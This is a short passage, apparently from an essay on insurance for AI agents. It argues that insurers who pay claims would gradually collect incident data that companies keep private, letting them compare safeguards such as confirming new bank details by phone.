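Insurers also need to know how often agents fail and which safeguards help, but companies keep most incidents private. Unlike an insurer that excludes AI altogether, one that pays claims would gradually collect this information, because its customers have to report a loss to be paid. It could then compare, for example, the losses of firms that confirm new bank details by phone with those of firms that don't.
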